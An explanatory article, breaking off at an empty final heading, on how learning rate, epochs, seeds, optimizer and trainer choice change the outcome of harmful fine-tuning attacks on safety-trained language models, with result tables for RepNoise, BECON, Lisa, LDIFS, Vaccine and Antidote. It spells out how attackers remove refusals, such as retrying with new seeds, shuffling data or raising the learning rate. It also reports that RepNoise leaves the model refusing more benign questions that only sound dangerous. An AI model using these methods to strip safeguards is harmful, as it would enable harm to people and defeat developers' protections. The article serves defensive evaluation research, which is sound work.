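# How learning rate, step count, optimizer and adapter choice change the results of harmful fine-tuning tests

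## Harmful fine-tuning and the settings an evaluator must choose

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons and other harms. In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone removes this refusal by training the model further on examples that lead it to comply. A defense is a change the developer makes to the model before release so that such training fails or requires more resources. To test a defense, an evaluator must run the attack and choose its training settings. The same defended model can pass under one choice of settings and fail under another.

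### What safety training changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which will often comply with a harmful request. Developers then adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe the usual mixture of methods in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization both use human judgments about which of two answers is better.

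Much of the resulting change is in the first few words of the answer. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also compared the token probabilities of safety-trained and base models at each position in the answer and found that they differed mainly at the start.

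Fine-tuning on harmful answers acts on the same opening positions. The safety-trained model gives a compliant opening very low probability, so the training error there is large and produces large changes to the weights. When the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 87.9 percent after six updates. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that safety training concentrates at the start, even though the model trains on whole refusals, because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun and so leaves little to learn. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as known that the safety training of current models is shallow in this sense.

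### Who runs the training

In the open-weight setting, the attacker downloads the published weights and runs the model on their own machine, so monitoring and content filters do not help. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) lists what the attacker controls, namely the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. Because the developer can act only before release, the attacker can choose a training budget in response to the defended weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TamperBench* that only protection already present in the released weights remains, since methods that intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards require a provider who controls the process.

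With a fine-tuning service, by contrast, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training, and the customer can use the resulting model but never gets its weights. *Antibody* (2026), a defense for this setting, assumes that the attack comes through the uploaded dataset, some percentage of which is harmful, and that the provider fully controls the training. Limiting customers' control over settings has not made such services safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service when the number of epochs was the only setting customers could change. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent.

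OpenAI's API reference page, *Create fine-tuning job*, now lists three settings for a standard job, which are the batch size, a learning rate multiplier, and the number of epochs. It has no field for choosing another optimizer or a longer warm-up. OpenAI is also winding the service down. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, tightened the rule in July, and will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027. An evaluator has fewer attacks to consider for a hosted service than for published weights, because a provider can restrict training to settings it has tested, while a developer who publishes weights cannot.

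### The update rule and its settings

Fine-tuning needs a measure of error. For a training example *i*, consisting of a request *u* and a wanted answer *a*, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer:

ℓᵢ(θ) = −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights. The loss is high when the wanted answer is improbable and falls towards zero as it becomes certain. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓᵢ(θ), gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would increase, so training moves the weights the opposite way. In its simplest form the update is

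θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · gₜ, where gₜ = (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

with the sum running over the B examples in the current batch. One application of this rule is a *step*. The *learning rate* ηₜ scales how far the weights move at step t, and B is the *batch size*. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set.

The number of examples N, the batch size and the number of epochs E together fix the number of steps:

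steps = E × (N / B), with N / B rounded up if the trainer keeps an incomplete last batch

The number of epochs determines how many steps an attack takes only in combination with the number of examples, N, and the batch size, B. In the smallest attack that Qi and colleagues ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2023, ten examples in batches of ten made one step per epoch, so five epochs took five steps. Those five steps raised the share of harmful answers from 0.3 to 50 percent. Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples in batches of eight, which gives 1,125 steps per epoch and 3,375 steps over three epochs.

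A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy by averaging over more examples. It also means fewer steps if the evaluator fixes the number of epochs, or more data if the evaluator fixes the number of steps. For example, 1,000 steps use 32,000 examples at a batch size of 32 and 64,000 at a batch size of 64. A comparison between two batch sizes is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether epochs or steps stayed constant.

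The learning rate usually changes during a run according to a rule called the *schedule*. A constant schedule keeps ηₜ at one value. Cosine decay lowers it along half a cosine wave, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches zero at the last step. Many runs begin with a *warm-up*, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. Early gradients can be very large, and small first steps keep them from pushing the weights to useless values. Zloczower and colleagues used 337 of their 3,375 steps for warm-up, about a tenth. At step 100 of such a run, the learning rate has reached only about 30 percent of its peak, whereas a separate attack planned for 100 steps would have finished its schedule by then. They note that their early checkpoints do not show the least training that an attacker with a shorter schedule would need.

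The *optimizer* is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses gₜ directly, as in the formula above. AdamW, the common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. As a result, a weight with persistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. AdaFactor is similar but stores the squared averages in compressed form to save memory. Because the optimizer rescales the gradient before the learning rate multiplies it, a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ can produce a substantial attack under AdamW but almost no change in the weights under SGD.

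The evaluator must also choose which weights to train. *Full-parameter tuning* can change every weight in the model. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which takes far less memory and limits the model's weight changes to low-rank updates.

The *seed* fixes the random choices of a run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's added matrices. Reusing a seed makes a run mostly repeatable. Microsoft says in *Create a fine-tuning job*, the reference page for its own service, that the same seed and settings should give the same result but may not in rare cases. A different seed changes the random choices and can change the result, so an attacker whose run fails can try again with a new seed.

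These settings affect safety even when the model has no special defense and the training data is harmless. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, and varied the settings. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more. Training for more epochs did not reliably weaken it further, probably because the model overfitted and began to give poor answers, including to harmful requests. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the longest run is the strongest attack.

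### What a table of results covers

A harmfulness score measures how fully a model complies with a set of harmful requests, usually as judged by another model. A utility score measures how well the model still performs ordinary tasks, for example by its accuracy on exam questions.

Evaluators need to measure both how harmful the model's answers are and whether they are still coherent, because an attack that makes the model incoherent is of no use to the attacker. Harmfulness scales differ between benchmarks, and there is no fixed way to convert a score on one to a score on another. The judge that Qi and colleagues used in 2023 rates each answer from 1 to 5, and they also report the share of answers with the top rating. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1.

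*H(m, c, s)* is the harmfulness score of model *m* after an attack with configuration *c* and seed *s*. A configuration specifies every setting above except the seed, and attacks on different data count as different configurations. A results table in a defense paper reports a few values of *H*. The study by Zloczower and colleagues has 84 runs, which is large for the field, but they cover four base models, each tested undefended and with six defenses. Each defended model is therefore tested with one seed and three configurations, which differ only in peak learning rate.

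A claim that the defense is robust is about many more values. If C is the set of configurations open to the attacker and φ is the highest acceptable harmfulness, the claim reads

H(m, c, s) ≤ φ for every c in C and every seed s

C is large even when the evaluator considers only a few values for each setting. Five learning rates, four training lengths, three optimizers, two batch sizes and the choice between full-parameter tuning and LoRA make 240 configurations, or 1,200 runs with five seeds each. Because any run above φ refutes the claim, the claim remains open even after a hundred runs below φ. Those runs are even weaker evidence if the evaluator never checked that the same configurations succeed against the undefended model, since an attack too weak to break an unprotected model can't test the protection.

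The threshold φ comes from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out what a successful defense would have to achieve. The paper distinguishes *strong resistance*, where harmfulness stays at or below φ however many steps the attacker takes, from *weak resistance*, where the attacker can eventually succeed but needs more steps than they can run. A test at a single training length cannot establish either one. The paper advises evaluators to train on as many samples or for as many epochs as possible, and to repeat the attack at many learning rates, from one too low for any learning up to one high enough to ruin the model.

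### The average user and the determined adversary

The claim that a defense makes a model robust to fine-tuning can mean either average-case safety or worst-case security, terms Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) use in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

The average-case claim concerns a user who fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose and might accidentally remove its refusals. In the Alpaca experiment at the officially recommended settings, a single epoch raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3 to 16.1 percent, even though the data was not meant to contain harmful examples. This claim depends on the typical value of H over the configurations that such users choose, and a few sensible defaults are a reasonable sample of those. A defense that lowered the share from 16 to 2 percent would be worth having even if an expert could break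 it quickly.

The worst-case claim concerns an adversary who wants to remove the model's refusals and will change settings until they are gone. The typical value of H hardly matters in this case, because the adversary keeps only the most successful run. If one seed in five breaks the defense, that only slightly weakens an average-case claim but refutes a worst-case one, since the attacker just has to repeat the run a few times.

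A worst-case claim can still have limits. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover explosives. A similar claim about a model would specify the permitted training methods, the range of settings and the budget. Without these limits, a reader who learns of a successful new attack cannot tell whether it contradicts the original claim or falls outside it.

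## Representation noising under other learning rates, epochs and seeds

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed RepNoise, a defense for models whose weights an attacker can download. In the paper's main test, harmfulness stayed close to its starting level through six attacks, but the appendices describe other attacks that defeat RepNoise. Two later papers found more successful attacks, some of which differ from the original ones only in the order of the training data or in the training code.

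### How RepNoise works

Each layer of a model turns the input text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which serve as the model's internal representation of the text. Earlier studies suggested that safety training leaves the representations of harmful text mostly intact and teaches the model to avoid using them, which would explain why a few steps of fine-tuning bring harmful answers back. RepNoise is meant to destroy these representations, so that an attacker would have to rebuild them.

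RepNoise is itself a round of fine-tuning, which the developer carries out before release. Its data consist of 10,000 harmful questions, each with one harmful answer and one safe answer, such as a refusal. The training minimizes a loss with three terms:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the ordinary training loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low stops the rest of the procedure from damaging the model's general language ability.

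The ascent term is the training loss on the harmful answers. It has a minus sign in the total loss, so minimizing the total raises this term and makes harmful answers less probable. The term can grow large enough to outweigh the others, so the code uses its logarithm. The code also computes it at every layer, by passing each layer's activations directly to the output stage, which normally receives only the last layer's activations.

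The noise term is the distance between the activations on harmful text and random draws from a normal distribution. The reason for it is that a network's output Y depends on the input X only through the activations Z, so

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the activations on harmful text were pure noise, I(X; Z) would be zero, and the later layers would have nothing from which to build a relevant answer. The harmful and the safe text share the same question, so a mask removes the shared words from the ascent and noise terms.

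For the experiments on harmful questions, Rosati and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.001. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the two letters, but the later discussion of β fits the formula above.)

The finished model may not have lost the information. The exact distribution of the activations is unknown, so the code compares a batch of activations with a batch of noise. A batch can look like noise as a whole while each activation still depends on the text that produced it. Rosati and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a text was harmful. On RepNoise with β at 0.001, the value in the main test, the classifier's accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original model, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.065). An earlier version with β at 4 had shown a clear drop in accuracy.

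The paper models an attack as a path through the space of possible weights and argues that a lower I(X; Z) makes the harmful end of the path harder to reach. The simplified formula for this doesn't include the learning rate, so the theory can't predict the learning rate at which the defense should fail, and only tests can find it.

### The main test

The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm. Rosati and colleagues attacked with 1,000 or 10,000 examples at learning rates of 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵. Each attack ran for one epoch with a batch size of eight, or 125 and 1,250 steps respectively. They used the Adam optimizer (a close relative of AdamW) and a cosine schedule, with a warm-up over the first tenth of the steps. They trained a small classifier on BeaverTails and averaged its output for the "harmful" label over 300 test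 questions to get a score between 0 and 1.

The defended and undefended models both started at 0.05. The undefended model rose to 0.47 in the weakest attack and to between 0.72 and 0.74 in the other five. The model defended with RepNoise stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 in all six attacks.

In this first version of the test, the defender had the advantage of using the same examples that the attacker later used, but this made little difference. When Rosati and colleagues defended with 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 others, the scores were 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 at the three learning rates.

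In the same table, the result for Security Vectors depends on the learning rate. Security Vectors is an older defense for settings in which the developer controls the fine-tuning. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the lowest of the three learning rates, it ranked first, scoring 0.07 and 0.08 for the two sizes of attack, slightly better than RepNoise at 0.08 and 0.12. At 8 × 10⁻⁵ its scores worsened to 0.52 and 0.66.

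Weak attacks can also hide whether a part of a defense does anything. Without the noise term, RepNoise still scored 0.08 against 1,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁵, exactly as the full method did. At 8 × 10⁻⁵ it scored 0.32 with 1,000 examples and 0.71 with 10,000. Rosati and colleagues found something similar when they kept the model's last layer frozen during the defense. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ the score was 0.08 after 1,000 attack examples and 0.67 after 10,000. (Freezing the first ten layers left no protection at all, which supports their view that the defense has to reach deep into the network.)

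The results for a version without the mask are harder to explain:

| Learning rate | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 | 0.74 |

Three of these attacks fail and three succeed, and neither more data nor a higher learning rate consistently helps the attacker. So even if this defense stops one strong attack, an evaluator cannot assume that it will stop all weaker ones.

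Rosati and colleagues also tuned the defense far more than the attack. They chose RepNoise's settings by a grid search over five values of α, six of β, seven learning rates and three training lengths. That makes 630 combinations, while the main table covers six attacks.

### The usable range of learning rates

An appendix to the RepNoise paper gives results across the kind of range that *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, an earlier paper by much of the same team, recommends:

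| Learning rate | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.00, not fluent |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.77 | 0.00, not fluent |
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00, not fluent | 0.00, not fluent |

At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the undefended model barely changes, so RepNoise's low score does not show that it protects the model. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, neither model can still produce fluent text. Only learning rates between these two can test the defense.

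Two of RepNoise's scores inside this window are zero because the model no longer wrote fluently and the classifier found nothing harmful in the broken text. A reader who saw only the scores would take these for the best results in the table, but the model had not gone on refusing. The attacker still failed in both cases, whereas the same learning rate would have made the undefended model harmful and left it fluent.

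The defense fails somewhere between learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the table has no results between those values. In a separate appendix on stronger attacks, Rosati and colleagues report that training on 10,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised the score to 0.74, the same as for an undefended model. They report that training ruins the model's text at about 8 × 10⁻⁴, but the table already shows broken text at 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the upper limit for a usable learning rate is only approximate.

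One epoch over 10,000 examples still takes 1,250 training steps at the higher learning rate, so an attacker could have broken the defense in the same number of steps as the main test by changing only the learning rate.

Rosati and colleagues say they left this result out of the main text because they wanted to show learning rates and sample sizes at which other methods had succeeded. However, they warn in a main-text footnote that stronger attacks with a thorough search over settings still succeed and that RepNoise is not yet a comprehensive defense. They also mention higher learning rates and more data in the limitations section.

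### Longer training, other seeds and other data

A second epoch also defeats RepNoise, but only with 10,000 examples and a learning rate of at least 8 × 10⁻⁵. The attacker must also double the number of steps, to 2,500.

The seed matters as much as either of these settings. The main results used seed 42. With seed 17, RepNoise withstood three epochs at 8 × 10⁻⁵, and in one-epoch attacks with 10,000 examples it held at every learning rate up to the point where the text broke down. With seed 7, it failed after a single epoch at 8 × 10⁻⁵ but held at lower learning rates. Rosati and colleagues call this sensitivity a limitation and give it as their reason for not reporting averages over seeds.

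The appendix does not separate variation caused by the defense's seed from variation caused by the attack's seed, and the two have different implications. If the defense's seed is the cause, a developer who tries enough seeds and tests each result may find a sturdy model to release. If the attack's seed is the cause, an attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model, and the developer can do nothing about it after release. Rosati and colleagues seem to have the defense in mind, as they say that the sensitivity makes good defenses harder to find and hope that a better search over settings will help.

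RepNoise is also sensitive to the attacker's choice of data. Rosati and colleagues ran a small attack with 100 examples, batches of 64 and 25 epochs, or about 50 steps, starting from a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The score was 0.06 with BeaverTails examples and 0.74 with examples built on HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions. A further round of defense on 230 other HEx-PHI examples brought the HEx-PHI score down to 0.01, so the method works on the new data once the developer has some of it, but a developer cannot count on having samples of the data an attacker will use.

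RepNoise protects a model less when the attack data differs more from the data used for the defense. Rosati and colleagues also attacked with a set of toxic text continuations. RepNoise stopped this attack when it had trained on the same kind of text, with toxicity scores of at most 0.07. When it had trained on BeaverTails instead, the scores at the three learning rates were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.40, 0.74 and 0.71 without any defense. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model ended up more toxic than the undefended one.

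### Shuffled data and a standard trainer

In their paper on the durability of safeguards, Qi and colleagues answered part of the question about seeds. They attacked the RepNoise team's released weights, so the defense was the same in every run and only the attack could vary.

The original attack code presented the training examples in a fixed order, and the model always chose the most probable next token when answering the test questions, so nothing in the procedure was random. Qi and colleagues ran the code unchanged and reproduced the published results. They then switched on shuffling, so the examples came in a different order in each run, and repeated every attack with five seeds. They kept the original settings, data, code and harmfulness classifier.

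The published scores fell within the range of these new runs, but at 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model. Qi and colleagues do not claim this for 3 × 10⁻⁵ with this code. The published scores of 0.10 to 0.13 at the two higher learning rates were therefore correct for one order of the data, but another order of the same data could give a score several times as high. Most fine-tuning code shuffles the data by default, and shuffling does not make an attack stronger in any usual sense, since the number of steps and the learning rate stay the same.

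Qi and colleagues next replaced the training code. The original attack used a trainer that Rosati and colleagues had written themselves, and Qi and colleagues switched to the supervised fine-tuning trainer from Hugging Face, whose software libraries are widely used to train language models. They again kept the attacked weights, settings, data and evaluation the same. With this trainer, the attacks succeeded more often and varied less, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the original Llama-2-7B-Chat.

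The two trainers use different optimizers and slightly different loss masking, which determines which tokens count towards the training error (only those in the answer, for example, or those in the question too). Because several things changed at once, the comparison cannot identify which of them weakened the defense, but it does show that details left out of a list of settings such as the learning rate and number of epochs can determine the outcome.

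However, using a standard trainer is not enough to make an attack succeed. Rosati and colleagues had used the same Hugging Face library for their 100-example attacks, and the one with BeaverTails data, which had a low learning rate and very few steps, failed. The successful attacks by Qi and colleagues used the learning rates of the original main test.

The re-evaluation is more damaging than the failure at 3 × 10⁻⁴ because Qi and colleagues mostly stayed within the conditions under which the original paper had claimed success, and the defense still failed. A defender could answer the failure at 3 × 10⁻⁴ by limiting the claim to learning rates below 10⁻⁴. Qi and colleagues found similar problems in TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), another defense for open weights. They still credit both methods as early progress and allow that such defenses may make attacks harder in some cases.

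### BECON and a ranking that changes with the seed

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested RepNoise over a much wider range of learning rates and epochs to compare it with their own defense, BECON.

BECON reshapes the harmful loss, which is the training loss on harmful answers as a function of the weights. It is meant to slow an attacker's training in two ways. It flattens the loss around the released weights, so that the gradient there is small. It also makes the curvature very uneven, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A learning rate low enough to be stable in the steep directions then makes little progress in the flat ones. The condition number κ = σ_max / σ_min, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, measures this unevenness.

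The full loss that BECON minimizes is

L_align + λ₁ · L_plateau + λ₂ · L_cn-min − λ₃ · L_cn-max

L_align is the ordinary training loss on safe answers to harmful requests. L_plateau measures how far the harmful loss would fall after one small step in the attacker's direction. The other two terms approximate the smallest and largest curvature, which would require far too much computation for a large model. To estimate them, Nguyen and colleagues split each batch of harmful examples into small groups and compute the squared length of each group's gradient. Training then lowers the smallest of these values and raises the largest.

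Earlier work had relied on the condition number alone. Its argument used a known result that puts an upper limit on an attacker's remaining distance from the best weights, a limit that shrinks slowly when κ is large. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an upper limit that shrinks slowly does not prevent the attacker from getting there quickly. They therefore derive a lower limit on how much harmful loss remains after t + 1 steps. For small learning rates η it is

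L(θₜ₊₁) − L\* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ · (L(θ₀) − L\*) − (η/2)(1 − σ_min·η/2) · Σ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ · ‖∇L(θᵢ)‖²

where L\* is the lowest possible harmful loss and the sum runs over steps i = 1 to t. A high limit is good for the defender. It rises when κ is large and when the gradients are small, which is the reason for combining the two ideas. It falls as the attacker takes more steps or raises the learning rate. Unlike the theory behind RepNoise, this one predicts that the defense will weaken as the attacker changes those two settings.

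The proof assumes that the loss surface curves upwards in every direction and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. Real attacks meet neither condition. AdamW, which Nguyen and colleagues used in their own attacks, rescales gradients, so small gradients should slow it much less than they slow plain gradient descent. The formula explains why the settings matter but is little help in predicting which settings will let a real attack succeed.

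Nguyen and colleagues trained both defenses on Llama-2-7B and attacked with LoRA, using only harmful BeaverTails examples. Their score is the percentage of answers to 699 harmful questions that a moderation model flags, so it is not comparable with the 0-to-1 scores above. They kept the examples for defense, attack and evaluation strictly apart because they had found overlaps between these sets in earlier work. Each result in the table comes from a single seed. They varied the epochs and the learning rate separately. The matching scores in the two sets of results indicate that they held the learning rate at 1 × 10⁻⁵ while varying the epochs, and used five epochs while varying the learning rate.

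| Learning rate | Epochs | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 13.02 | 1.00 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 16.31 | 3.43 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 15.74 | 27.47 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 43.35 | 50.21 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 75 | 53.51 | 50.50 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 55.79 | 52.50 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 10.16 | 1.14 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 9.63 | 34.33 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 54.51 | 47.93 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 52.36 | 54.79 |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 5 | 56.08 | 54.51 |

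BECON is clearly better against the mildest attacks, and RepNoise appears better at 20 and 50 epochs and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Against the strongest attacks, both end up between about 50 and 56 percent, and such small differences are weak evidence about which defense is better. An evaluator could support either ranking by choosing which row to report.

Nguyen and colleagues then repeated two of the rows in which RepNoise had done better, this time with three seeds:

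| Attack | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise beat BECON in both rows with the first seed, which was the one used for the single-seed results, but BECON did better in both rows with the other two seeds. Averaged over the three seeds, BECON did better at 20 epochs, and the two were about equal at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. At that learning rate, RepNoise's scores ranged over more than 36 points, while BECON's stayed within 1.5.

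In the single-seed results, RepNoise seems to work at learning rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then fail at 1 × 10⁻⁴, where the score rises from 9.63 to 54.51. With the other two seeds, it has already mostly failed at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so much of the apparent jump comes from one seed's unusually good result.

The choice of which rows to repeat favors BECON, though. RepNoise had done better than BECON in four rows, and Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of those and none of the rows that BECON had won. When results vary this much between seeds, repeating only a rival's best results tends to make the rival look worse, even if the two defenses are equally good. This weakens the evidence that BECON is better on average. The repeats are still solid evidence that RepNoise varies widely between seeds, especially as Rosati and colleagues and Qi and colleagues had found the same instability with other code.

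In a further test of full-parameter attacks on BECON with 100 harmful examples, scores stayed below 6 percent for up to five epochs and at learning rates up to 1 × 10⁻⁵. The results include no undefended model for comparison, so they do not show whether the attacks were strong enough to break one.

### What the defenses still achieve

Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. They add that no current defense protects evenly across all configurations, and that the defenses' similar scores under the strongest attacks suggest a limit common to all of them. BECON also makes models less accurate on ordinary tasks. With BECON, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.30 to 71.74 percent, and accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 18.17 to 15.97 percent.

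RepNoise does less damage to general ability. The treated model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed within 0.02 of the original model's, and it learned five harmless tasks about as well. However, it fully answered only 71 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 88 percent for the original model.

RepNoise gives some protection against an attacker who makes one attempt, at a moderate learning rate, with data similar to the developer's. Even with the seeds less favorable to RepNoise, the 20-epoch attacks reached only 37 and 44 percent, compared with 50 to 56 percent for the strongest attacks. But an attacker whose first attempt fails can shuffle the data and try again, or raise the learning rate, which takes no extra compute.

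RepNoise also isn't clearly useful for protecting people who weaken a model's refusals by accident. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the original model and the RepNoise model on the harmless Alpaca data, then had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of their answers to harmful questions from 1 to 5. The original model's score rose from 1.02 to 1.68, and the RepNoise model's rose from 1.16 to 2.13.

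## Defenses tested for more epochs and more steps

RepNoise failed when Rosati and colleagues added a second epoch at a high enough learning rate. Customers of a fine-tuning service have good reason to make the same change when a task is hard to learn, and OpenAI's standard fine-tuning job lets them set the number of epochs and a learning rate multiplier. A defense for such a service has to work across the full range of settings the provider allows.

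### Learning rate and epochs in a fine-tuning service

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) tested four earlier defenses over such a range. RepNoise and Vaccine act before the customer's fine-tuning. Vaccine perturbs the model's activations during safety training, so that the refusals the model learns will survive later disturbance. Lisa and LDIFS act during the customer's fine-tuning, so only a provider can apply them. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, and penalizes large changes to the weights. LDIFS penalizes activations that drift from those of the safety-trained model.

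Huang and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA and AdamW on another 5,000, of which 20 percent were harmful and the rest were GSM8K mathematics problems. The harmfulness score is the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful questions that a moderation model flags. The table gives the scores after 20 epochs, with GSM8K accuracy in parentheses. The last column shows Huang and colleagues' own method, Antidote.

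| Learning rate | No defense | Vaccine | RepNoise | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 (4.3) | 46.5 (1.8) | 52.5 (4.8) | 52.3 (4.0) | 53.2 (4.0) | 53.5 (4.1) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 (14.0) | 66.0 (10.9) | 70.1 (12.6) | 55.0 (5.7) | 56.1 (4.8) | 61.8 (11.2) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 (23.1) | 79.4 (25.5) | 79.0 (24.9) | 64.4 (13.6) | 59.0 (5.4) | 65.6 (17.5) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 (21.9) | 80.6 (24.2) | 80.2 (23.5) | 73.2 (21.9) | 68.5 (6.1) | 65.3 (16.1) |
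| 10⁻³ | 79.8 (23.3) | 77.5 (25.8) | 75.5 (24.7) | 77.3 (24.7) | 78.5 (14.1) | 68.8 (20.4) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the earlier defenses fail at large learning rates, which is a fair description of Lisa and LDIFS. At 10⁻⁵ these two lowered the score by 16 and 21 points relative to the undefended model, but at 10⁻³ they lowered it by less than three. RepNoise made no clear difference at any learning rate, so this test is no evidence that a higher rate broke it. Huang and colleagues had also lowered its α from 1 to 0.1 because the original value made training unstable. Vaccine lowered the score by a few points at the two lowest rates and had no consistent benefit at higher ones.

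A provider can't simply impose a low learning rate, because at 10⁻⁷ the model hardly learned any mathematics. Lisa and LDIFS did best at rates where they also kept the model from learning the customer's task, and LDIFS limited accuracy to about 6 percent even at 10⁻⁴.

The sweep over epochs, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, has the same pattern:

| Epochs | No defense | Vaccine | RepNoise | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
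|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 (21.0) | 75.8 (20.4) | 76.3 (19.7) | 55.4 (4.5) | 56.7 (4.9) | 61.5 (13.6) |
| 5 | 78.9 (25.8) | 82.1 (26.0) | 79.5 (26.2) | 54.8 (4.5) | 61.5 (5.0) | 66.8 (17.8) |
| 10 | 79.9 (26.5) | 79.6 (25.1) | 79.0 (26.1) | 71.5 (21.7) | 64.9 (5.7) | 66.6 (19.8) |
| 20 | 77.8 (21.9) | 80.6 (24.2) | 80.2 (23.5) | 73.2 (21.9) | 68.5 (6.1) | 65.3 (16.1) |
| 40 | 78.7 (24.6) | 80.4 (22.6) | 80.8 (22.7) | 75.0 (24.4) | 72.4 (6.1) | 63.6 (13.9) |

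Between five and ten epochs, Lisa's harmfulness score rose by almost 17 points and its math accuracy rose from 4.5 to 21.7 percent. Lisa looked safe at five epochs because it had slowed all learning, including on the customer's math task.

Vaccine and RepNoise had already failed after one epoch, so the sweep doesn't show how much training they withstood. One epoch here contains 1,000 harmful examples, ten times as many as Qi and colleagues needed to break Llama-2-7B-Chat. To find the point of failure, a test would have to measure the score during the first epoch.

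### Repairing the model afterwards

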